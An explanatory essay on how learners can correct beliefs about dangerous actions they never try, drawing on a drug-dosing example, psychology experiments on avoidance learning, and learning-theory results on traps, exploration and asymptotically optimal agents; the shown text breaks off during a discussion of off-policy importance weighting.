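# How a learner can correct its beliefs about dangerous actions without trying them

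## Why beliefs about avoided actions stay wrong

In statistics and artificial intelligence, a learner (or agent) is a system, such as a person, firm or computer program, that chooses actions, observes their outcomes and updates its beliefs. Learners mostly find out what an action does by taking it, but they can't rely on this when a single trial could be ruinous. Several fields have encountered this problem separately. Computer scientists study it as safe exploration, statisticians face it whenever they estimate the effect of a treatment that nobody in their data received, and psychologists see it in experiments on avoidance.

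Suppose a hospital system sets doses of a drug. Its records cover patients who received between 1 and 6 mg, and one in ten of those who received 6 mg was seriously harmed. The system must now form a belief about 8 mg, which no patient in the records received but which might help people who are still ill after 6 mg. Some of the harm is permanent. A catastrophe is a loss that no later success can make up for, and the risk of one keeps the system from giving 8 mg to fifty people and counting how many are harmed.

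The system picks doses by a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and its current policy gives 8 mg a probability of zero. Its beliefs consist of world-models, which are hypotheses that give the probability of each outcome for every action, tried or untried. For simplicity, suppose there are only two. The probability that 8 mg causes serious harm is 0.6 under model A and 0.13 under model B. The models agree on every dose up to and including 6 mg, and both give 6 mg a 0.10 probability of serious harm. The system's prior probabilities, which it holds before looking at the records, are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, or odds of 9 to 1 on A. Its posterior probabilities are those it holds after looking.

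### Why more low-dose records do not help

Write D for the records, each of which consists of a dose and an outcome. Bayes' rule for the odds between two hypotheses is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is a product with one term for each record, and each term has two parts. The first is the probability that the patient received that dose. The policy sets this probability from earlier records, whichever model is true, so it is the same in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The second is the probability of the outcome given the dose. For doses up to 6 mg, A and B give the same probability, so this cancels too. Every term is therefore 1, and the posterior odds are 9 × 1 × 1 × … = 9, however many records there are.

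The first cancellation depends on who chose the doses. If a doctor with private knowledge of 8 mg had chosen them, her always stopping at 6 mg would be a clue about the risk at 8 mg. Without such a person, more records only make the estimate for 6 mg more precise, while the system's estimate for 8 mg stays at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 0.55. It stays there because the records contain no 8 mg doses, not because the system has made an error of reasoning. Learning theorists have formal proofs, starting from this kind of gap in the data, that agents must explore. Statisticians guard against such gaps with the condition of overlap, which requires every action under study to have had some chance of appearing in the data.

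Each harmless dose of 8 mg would multiply the odds on A by 0.4/0.87, so three in a row would bring them from 9 to 1 down to slightly below even. But if A is true, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the three patients given these doses would be seriously harmed.

### Two errors with different fates

If B is true but the system thinks 8 mg will probably injure the patient, it never gives that dose and keeps its false belief. If instead A is true and the system starts with odds of 9:1 in favor of B, it estimates the risk of injury at about 0.18 and gives the dose if it accepts that risk. Each injury then multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.6/0.13, or about 4.6, so two injured patients in a row raise those odds from 1:9 to more than 2:1. Injuries can therefore correct a false belief that an action is safe, but a false belief that it is dangerous prevents the trial that would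 correct it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on a hot one or a cold one. They used it to explain why people and organisations often look averse to risk and change, without assuming any underlying aversion. A learner that repeats what has succeeded and drops what has failed becomes biased against alternatives that look worse at first than they are, especially risky or novel ones. Denrell and March also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens this bias but makes the learner persist longer with alternatives that really are bad.

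The effect can occur without complete avoidance or faulty inference. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner estimating the value of an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative, and averages all of them. The expected result is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of such learners end up with a negative average. This happens because the extra draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. An initial average of +1 shrinks, on average, to 1/6 after ten more draws, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more.

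Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner only partly avoids this problem, even though it gives less weight to small samples. Bayesian learners' beliefs are unbiased on average, in that their mean equals the prior mean. But most learners end up below it: 53.4 percent in a simulation with the same sampling rule, and 57.7 percent when the payoffs are noisier. Their beliefs are only mildly wrong, and they are balanced by a smaller number of optimists, who took bigger samples and hold more extreme beliefs. The effect fades as samples accumulate, but the dosing system's policy never samples 8 mg.

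Whether people behave this way with a simple gamble is less certain. Denrell considers the experimental support good and also points to field data on risk-taking by company executives. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert report two experiments in which the options' payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. A probable reason is that a loss in the laboratory is only a few points, so people soon try the risky option again and can correct a belief that would stay wrong if they kept avoiding it.

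### Beans and bees

The evidence is firmer where people must learn which of many things to avoid. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play BeanFest, a computer game in which the player survives by eating beans. Each bean either adds or removes ten units of energy, and no simple rule links its effect to its shape or number of speckles. A player who declines a bean learns nothing about it. After encountering each of 36 beans three times, the students sorted them into good and bad. They correctly identified 77 percent of the bad beans and 61 percent of the good ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Over the three rounds, they ate fewer and fewer bad beans but no more good ones than at the start.

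A second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether the gap arises because people remember bad outcomes better. Half of the students saw a bean's value only if they took it, and the other half also saw the effect each refused bean would have had. If better memory for bad outcomes were the cause, the gap should have appeared in both groups, but it appeared only in the first. Two further experiments encouraged people to take more beans, in one case by making good beans add ten points and bad ones subtract only two, and the gap narrowed without closing.

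In the last experiment, players read a handwritten tip, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. The tip was true for some players and false for others. Players who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as reliably as players who had been correctly warned. Most of those who wrongly believed the beans were bad kept avoiding them to the end, and as a group they did far worse on these beans in the final test than any other group. A minority ignored the false warning and learned that the beans were good. Among all players for whom the beans were good, the number of times they ate one correlated at 0.89 with getting them right afterwards.

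Fazio and colleagues also report a simulation in which a small neural network played the game. When trained with feedback on every bean, it sorted all 36 correctly. When trained only on the beans it "ate", it still classified nearly all the bad beans correctly, but only 70 percent of the good ones. A network that small has no fear of bad beans, so the asymmetry must come from limiting feedback to the beans that are eaten. Human players had a further bias that the network lacked. They tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even after the researchers accounted for what each player had learned, and even when players had received feedback on every bean. A person's caution about an untried dose may therefore rest partly on a similar bias.

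Players of the bean game could misjudge a bean because the beans were hard to tell apart. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) studied errors that come from drawing a category too broadly. Their 101 participants played beekeepers choosing which hives to harvest. The dangerous bees, a quarter of the varieties, were those with two particular features together. Players who learned nothing about the hives they skipped chose correctly on 71.5 percent of later test trials, compared with 81.5 percent for players who always saw the answer. Many in the first group relied on only one of the two features and avoided every bee that had it, including harmless ones. On average, the first group estimated that 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous and the fully informed group estimated 28.2 percent, while the true figure was 25 percent. The difference between the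 groups' estimates fell just short of statistical significance.

In a simulation, Rich and Gureckis gave one version of their learning model as much feedback as the model that fell into the trap, but spread it randomly across the bees, regardless of the model's choices. That version developed no lasting bias, so the problem was which cases the feedback covered. The dosing records have the same problem, since we would learn nothing about 8 mg from another million patients at 3 mg.

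This evidence is clear, but it comes from games in which a mistake lost a player ten points or ten cents. Any player could have corrected a false belief about a bean by eating it. In BeanFest, the only remedy that closed the gap completely was a line of text showing what a refused bean would have done. A hospital cannot supply that information for a dose it has never given.

### Dangers that a learner forgets

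Avoidance can also destroy a true belief. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, described this in deep Q-networks, the kind of program that had recently learned to play Atari video games from the score. Such a program uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward for each action in each situation, and keeps training the network on samples of its stored experience. While it plays badly, the samples contain plenty of disasters. Once it plays well, the disasters drop out of the store or, if the store keeps everything, become a negligible share of it. But the network uses the same weights for every situation, so training on safe situations keeps changing the estimates for dangerous ones, with little or no data to correct them. The program then drifts back towards the danger and has to experience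 it again to relearn that it is dangerous.

Adventure Seeker is a toy problem built to show this. A player stands on a slope, earns more the higher she stands, and dies if she steps over the edge at the top. A simple policy works well: go up when below a certain height and down when above it. The learning program found a good policy early, but with continued training it collapsed into always moving up. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the program settled into a steady rate of failures.

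Their remedy, intrinsic fear, gives danger a memory of its own. After each catastrophe the program files the last few situations before it in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. A second network trains on equal numbers from each and estimates F(s), the probability that situation s leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The main network, which would normally adjust its estimates towards r + max Q(s′, a′), now adjusts them towards

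r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the situation that follows, max Q(s′, a′) the estimated total from the best action there, and λ the weight of the penalty. With this addition the programs stopped dying in Adventure Seeker. Replaying the recorded catastrophes more often, without a second network, had not helped. The results on Atari games were uneven: in Asteroids the program scored higher and died less, while in Seaquest it scored higher and died about as often as before.

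*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this line of work, drawing on deep Q-networks and the psychology of human fear, including a study of how fears pass between parent and child. Intrinsic fear, as Lipton and colleagues designed it, gives a learner no way to acquire fears from others. Its store of dangers is empty until the first catastrophe, so the method only preserves knowledge gained from catastrophes that have already happened.

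Only learners that approximate forget in this way. A program that keeps a separate table entry for every situation does not, and neither does the dosing system, whose odds stay at exactly 9 to 1. Where forgetting does occur, it makes the hot stove effect harder to treat. Denrell and March observed that unreliable recall gives a wrongly rejected alternative another chance, but it also sends a deep Q-network over a cliff edge it had learned to avoid. Because memory preserves both true and false alarms, no setting of it can be right for both cases.

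### What would separate the two models

Liaw and Plaut (2026) model this problem formally in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, a program either runs an existing routine, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and receives exactly 0. Abstaining reveals nothing about what the routine would have done. They consider two worlds in which every situation is far from any where the routine is known to work. In one, the routine always earns 1, while in the other, a single use loses an amount comparable to the total available in the first. Only running the routine can reveal which world the program is in, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results in both without some further assumption supplied from outside.

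To separate A from B without giving anyone 8 mg, the dosing system needs either evidence from beyond the records or a further assumption. The evidence E must be more probable under one model than under the other, so that P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B). The assumption must rule one model out. For example, a limit on how steeply harm can rise with dose could rule out A, in which harm rises from 0.10 to 0.6 within 2 mg. Such an assumption would need its own support, because the low-dose records fit both models equally well.

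## Why learning theories make an agent try everything

The program in Liaw and Plaut's problem could always abstain and receive exactly 0. The problem is harder without that option. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from its observations which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The agent can't safely try either action, because it might get low reward forever, but it also can't rule either out without risking the loss of the high reward.

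*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on an idealised agent called AIXI, gives an example simple enough to calculate. There are two possible worlds, numbered 0 and 1, and the agent's first output is also 0 or 1. If the output matches the world's number, the agent earns 1 in every round. Otherwise it earns 0 in every round, whatever it does next. An agent that knew its world would earn T over T rounds. Compared with that, an agent that doesn't know its world and first outputs 1 with probability p loses an average of pT in world 0 and (1 − p)T in world 1. These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

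Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than a stated reference policy would, here the best policy for the agent's world. Learning theorists usually say that an agent learns its world if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average regret per round approaches zero. In Heaven or Hell, the average regret stays at one half or more in at least one world, however long the agent runs.

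In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a trap, a state with poor prospects from which the agent cannot return. In one world, the agent gets a reward of 1 per round as long as it chooses action a, but choosing b even once moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the roles of a and b are reversed. Trying either action would reveal which world the agent is in, but if it chose the wrong action, it would already be trapped.

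Many guarantees in learning theory rely on assumptions that rule out permanent harm. Some assume the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. Others assume the agent is returned to its starting point every so often. Neither assumption holds for a hospital using a drug that does permanent harm. Some theorists have therefore allowed for traps, which are states the agent can't recover from, and changed what counts as success.

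### Optimal from here on

The early AIXI paper suggested counting a wrong first choice in Heaven or Hell as one error instead of T lost rewards, on the ground that an agent with too little information doesn't deserve much blame. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, offer two definitions of success that are lenient in the same way. Write h for everything that has happened to the agent so far. The value V^π(h) is the reward that policy π can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over a class of worlds if, in every world of the class,

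V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time goes on.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all rounds so far goes to zero. An agent that meets only the weak definition can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of rounds in which it makes them goes to zero.

Both terms of the gap start from the agent's actual history. If the agent has walked into a trap, the definition compares it with the best that anyone could do from inside the trap. Nobody could do better there, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. In Heaven or Hell, every agent passes the test from the second round on. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and say it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps.

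Under these definitions, past mistakes don't count against an agent, but it must meet the standard in every world in the class considered. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable worlds, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could generate. In one world in their proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In another computable world, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever after. The agent never makes a run that long, so the two worlds look identical to it and it isn't strongly optimal in the second.

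An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. To explore is to take an action in order to learn its effects, not because it looks best. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t does so less and less often but never stops for good, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the same principle in an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable world, including random ones, as long as it does not keep becoming more farsighted over time. A year later they published a proof that this optimality has a downside.

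### The Try Everything lemma

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that in the true world no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption. Under it, they prove a result about any plan that a program could carry out and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely many times.

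To see why, suppose the recurring situation is a patient who is still ill after 6 mg, and the plan is to give 8 mg. The agent gives 8 mg exactly 100 times and then never again. Now consider a second world that is identical to the real one until someone gives 8 mg for the 101st time. From then on, every reward is the maximum. This is medically absurd, but a program could generate such a world by simulating the real one and counting doses, so it belongs to the class of computable worlds.

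Because the agent never gives the 101st dose, it would see the same things in the copy as in the real world and would behave the same way. But in the copy, whenever a new patient is still ill, the best possible value is 1, because one more dose would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's own value stays clearly below 1, because it gets the same rewards as in the real world, where the No Heaven assumption holds. The gap between the two values therefore never closes. A strongly optimal agent must close this gap in every computable world, so it can't have stopped after 100 doses. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number. Cohen and colleagues use induction for plans with several steps, since an agent that keeps completing all but the last step is, in a suitable copy, always one step away from heaven.

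No evidence can solve this problem, because the copy is consistent with every record the agent will ever have and the definition of optimality does not depend on how improbable a world is.

Excluding absurd worlds doesn't end the trials either. Suppose the class contains only models A and B from the dosing example, and that 8 mg is the better treatment if B is true. Under B, each injury at 8 mg has a probability of 0.13, so any finite series of injuries could occur, however long. If the agent might give up 8 mg for good after such a series, it might do so by bad luck when B is true, and it would fail a standard it must meet with probability 1. So it has to keep returning to 8 mg, however rarely, whether A or B is true. It could stop only if we accepted some chance, say 1 percent, that it would be stuck with the wrong belief.

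### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues use the lemma to prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an event accessible if, from some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a plan of fixed length would bring it about with at least some fixed probability ε. If an event stays accessible, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Each attempt multiplies the chance that the event has still not happened by at most 1 − ε, so after n attempts this chance is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero. If ε is 1 percent, this bound is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

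The paper's title refers to the destruction of the agent, but the theorem holds for every event, so it doesn't depend on a precise definition of destruction. If destruction never happens, it must have become inaccessible, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that takes away pens because people can hurt themselves with them. An agent in the real world that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to do anything. This doesn't apply to a chess program, which never had the ability to act in the real world. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the event happens, or it becomes inaccessible from situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

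A designer might hope to stop an agent of this kind from trying everything by violating the No Heaven assumption, that is, by arranging for the agent to receive near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent designed to recognise this arrangement could stop exploring, but its policy would then be effectively frozen. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, would still keep trying everything.

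A better objection is that the theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent that explored with probability 1/t in round t would make only about 14 exploratory choices in its first million rounds. If each carried a 1 percent risk of destruction, the agent would survive them all with probability 0.87. A hospital that planned to use a system for ten years could reasonably find this reassuring. But asymptotic optimality also gives no time by which the agent will perform well, so anyone who dismisses eventual destruction as too remote to matter can't count eventual good performance as a benefit.

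The result is also striking because asymptotic optimality is a weak standard, requiring only that an agent eventually do well from wherever it ends up. Researchers already knew that agents whose regret grows slowly in trap-free worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. Kosoy notes that the usual algorithms, which include a phase of random exploration, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotically optimal agents also fall into traps. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing a great deal.

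### The agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent would have treated the jump as the boy did. It updates its beliefs as the dosing system does, and always takes the course of action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is the extreme case, a Bayes-optimal agent that assigns some probability to every computable world. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau has since disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

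Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. An agent can press button 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or button 1, which either always gives 0 or gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to button 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/[2(i + 1)(i + 2)] to its rewards of 1 starting at time i. The probability that it gives 1 from the beginning, at time 0, is therefore 1/4. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

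If the agent always presses button 0, the agent's value is 0.5. Suppose it instead presses button 1 once, at time 0, and stays with it only if it gives a reward. With probability 0.25 it does, and the value is 1. Otherwise the agent gets nothing in that round and returns to button 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the trial is worthwhile.

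Now suppose the agent presses button 1 at time 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that the button never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Even if every remaining possibility gave the agent the full value of 1, another trial would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent presses button 0 instead. Pressing button 0 reveals nothing about button 1, so the estimate doesn't change and the agent never tries button 1 again. If button 1 starts to give rewards at time 150, the agent gets half of what it could from then on.

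A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring when it expects too little from another trial, not out of any special caution. Nothing in this example is dangerous, and a trial loses only half a unit of reward. The agent's expectation depends on its prior, as the dosing system's decision about 8 mg does. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that exploration is no longer worth the risk, and for a single dangerous action I think few people would disagree. But the agent may then be wrong forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives the general result that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

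A better algorithm cannot always make up for this. Suppose a prior gives probability q to one of Kosoy's two worlds and 1 − q to the other. The agent can do no better than choose the action that is more likely to be safe, which gives an average loss per round of the smaller of q and 1 − q, however long it goes on. Traps can make a prior unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm can bring this average loss to zero. But some priors with traps are learnable. If a sign in the starting state showed which action was fatal, the agent could read it and lose nothing. Kosoy's example is unlearnable because the agent can find out which action is fatal only by risking the trap.

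### Five dollars or ten

All these theories place the agent outside the world it acts on. The same problem also arises, without any danger, for agents that can reason about their own programs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program well enough, it may be able to work out in advance what it will do. Suppose it concludes that it will take the five, and so gives taking the ten a probability of zero. The probability of an outcome given that it takes the ten is the probability of both together divided by the probability of taking the ten. This is 0/0, so the value of taking the ten is undefined.

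A false value can fill this gap and then keep the agent from correcting it. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and takes the ten otherwise. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0." If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five. It would then get 5, and the part about the ten would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can also prove S. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

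Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, finds the same failure in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about an agent's own program, by running a simulated market. Simple programs called traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet badly lose their money and their influence on prices. Garrabrant's agent uses the market to estimate its expected utility given each choice. The five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, and the agent takes the five only if the estimate for the five is higher.

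Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the five and about 0 if the agent takes the ten. No other trader has enough money to move the prices, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five. The trader's bet on the five turns out to be accurate. Its bet on the ten was conditional on the agent taking the ten, which didn't happen, so the market cancels it. The trader has lost nothing and can place the same bets in every later round. Players of BeanFest who wrongly believed that a bean was bad had at least read a warning or had some bad luck. This agent has no such evidence against the ten, but it keeps taking the five because the bet on the ten is never settled.

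This is a worst case, since Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductor behaves this way. In the discussion below the post, Sam Eisenstat says that logical inductors are too complex to analyse precisely, so such cases are often the best available guide. He adds that a modified inductor, which gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, would solve this particular puzzle. In reply to another reader, he says that making the market treat every action as possible would not be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten.

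Demski and Garrabrant give an example of why it is not enough for an agent to be slightly unsure which action it will take. An agent is confident that it will take the left path. It knows that it might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad results. The agent's estimate of the value of going right is therefore well defined but very low, for reasons that have nothing to do with the path. If this is why the agent always goes left, its reasoning has failed.

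### Forcing the trial

The standard fix is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least a small probability ε. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the five whenever the market's probability for that choice is below ε, and follows the same rule for the ten. The wealthy trader then loses money on its false bets, and the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

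The repair requires the trial to happen, so it fails wherever a trial is unacceptable. Garrabrant notes that an agent making many decisions could cause a disaster this way. If model A were true and the dosing system gave 8 mg to ten (1 percent) of 1,000 patients who were still ill after 6 mg, it would seriously harm about six of the ten. Another 6 mg dose would have harmed about one of them, at the recorded rate.

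Epsilon-exploration can also give the wrong answer, because it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character. A theft that came from a rare random impulse might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant with a settled readiness to steal wouldn't get the job. If he learned about theft only from his random impulses, he would wrongly conclude that being ready to steal is profitable.

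Garrabrant gives a numerical example of a similar case. The agent's utility is (A + 100p)/1000, where A is the 5 or 10 that it takes and p is the market's probability that it takes the 5. Because the market sets p before it can know whether the agent will explore, taking the 10 earns slightly more than taking the 5 in every experiment, and the agent settles on the 10. Outside the rare exploratory rounds, its utility is about 0.01. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 0.105, ten times as much, but the agent could never learn this from its experiments.

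*Predictable Exploration*, a post on the same problem, considers letting others foresee the experiments. But if the agent can foresee them too, it must again estimate the value of actions it knows it won't take. The post's partial remedy is to let an earlier, less informed stage of the market choose a general policy, which a later stage applies. Its author calls this unprincipled and has no clear account of how early a stage the agent should trust. The dosing system can ignore this difficulty as long as 8 mg acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone predicted the dose, but the trial would still be dangerous.

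### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory that never assigns a value to an action the agent didn't take. The agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it.

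An agent must meet two conditions to count as a boundedly rational inductive agent. First, its estimates must not, on average and in the long run, exceed the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the hypothesis does badly enough in tests. A test is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends. Added up over all the tests, the rewards received must fall short of the rewards promised by an amount that grows without limit.

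These conditions are enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis "choose the ten and get 1" is correct in every test, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 1. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the ten nearly all the time. A hypothesis that predicts ruin from the ten can't prevent this, because the agent only has to test hypotheses that promise a higher reward.

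Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to compute such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control in an auction, and none can bid more than it has. The winner chooses the option, pays what it promised and keeps the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but has an infinite total, so it can always eventually afford another test. In one example from the paper, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis would receive about 14 units, enough to pay for 14 tests in which it promised 1 and delivered nothing.

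The agent doesn't need to explore at random, and Oesterheld and colleagues consider it implausible that rationality should require this. But it does need to test its hypotheses. If one of them keeps predicting that 8 mg will cure the patient, the agent has to give 8 mg repeatedly, at longer and longer intervals. The theory also cannot treat these tests as especially dangerous, because it concerns agents that maximise only the reward of the present decision, and the lowest possible reward is 0. If the patient dies, the hypothesis that recommended the dose loses at most one unit of its budget.

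### If the trial is forbidden

Suppose the hospital forbids 8 mg doses. An asymptotically optimal agent then loses its guarantee of optimality, because in some computable world maximal reward requires giving 8 mg. It can still be optimal among policies that obey the same rule, but the Try Everything lemma applies to all the remaining actions and every sequence of them. The agent will eventually give 6 mg twice in an hour unless the rule forbids that too. To make such an agent safe, the hospital would have to list every dangerous plan in advance, which requires the knowledge the agent was supposed to acquire.

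The Bayes-optimal agent loses much less. If it already thought 8 mg too dangerous, the rule changes nothing. If it thought the dose worth the risk, it loses the benefit it expected. Either way, it remains optimal among agents with the same prior and rule, since it never had a guarantee that its belief about 8 mg would become true.

If a rule bans the 8 mg dose and Garrabrant's agent never explores, the trader with the most money determines the market's estimate for that dose. This doesn't harm the agent's choices, because the rule already excludes the dose, but it would mislead a doctor who read the estimate as a forecast.

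A boundedly rational inductive agent can't refuse a dose that remains among its options. If it refused 8 mg, any hypothesis that predicted a higher reward for that dose would go untested, so the hypothesis's record would stay at 0 and the agent would have no permitted reason to reject it. To keep the agent from trying 8 mg, the hospital would have to remove that dose from the options. The agent could then meet both conditions again, but they would have no bearing on whether 8 mg is dangerous.

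Cohen and colleagues conclude that the usual goals of learning theory are unsuitable for dangerous worlds, and that researchers on safe exploration need to decide what to aim for instead. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues survey the ways around Heaven or Hell and find that researchers who allow for irreversible errors rely either on this kind of help or on prior knowledge, such as a policy already known to be safe.

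## Checking whether the data cover the action

Before the hospital asks for help or makes new assumptions, it should find out how much it can already learn about a dose from its records. In the standard statistical approach, Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have if she received dose a, with 1 meaning serious harm and 0 meaning none. Every patient has a Y(6) and a Y(8), called her potential outcomes, but the records can show at most one of them. The hospital wants to know the average of Y(8) over its patients, which is 0.6 if model A is true and 0.13 if model B is true.

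*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2024) lists three assumptions that let researchers calculate such an average from records. Consistency means that a patient who received dose a had the outcome Y(a). It fails if the same dose comes in versions with different effects, or if one patient's treatment affects another patient. No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of dose was unrelated to their potential outcomes. It fails if doctors reserved high doses for patients who looked sturdy and did not record that judgment. The third assumption is overlap, also called positivity.

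*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines overlap for a pair of policies. The logging policy produced the records, and it gives dose a to a patient with characteristics x with probability π₀(a|x). The target policy is the one whose results the hospital wants to predict, and it gives that dose with probability π(a|x). Overlap holds if π₀(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0. The same records can therefore cover one target policy and not another. The hospital's records may, for example, be adequate for comparing 4 mg with 6 mg.

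### Reweighting the records

Let m(x, a) be the probability of harm for patients with characteristics x if they receive dose a. The average harm under the target policy is

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) m(x, a)

If the first two assumptions hold, m(x, a) equals the harm rate among recorded patients with characteristics x who received dose a. But the records contain doses in the proportions that the logging policy chose, and the hospital has to correct for this. Multiplying and dividing by π₀(a|x) gives

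V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × m(x, a)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. Since P(x)π₀(a|x) is the probability that a record shows that kind of patient with that dose, the whole expression is an average over records, with each one counted according to its weight. From n records, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of record i and Yᵢ its outcome. If the logging policy gave a dose to one in five patients of some kind and the target policy would give it to two in five, each record of that dose counts twice.

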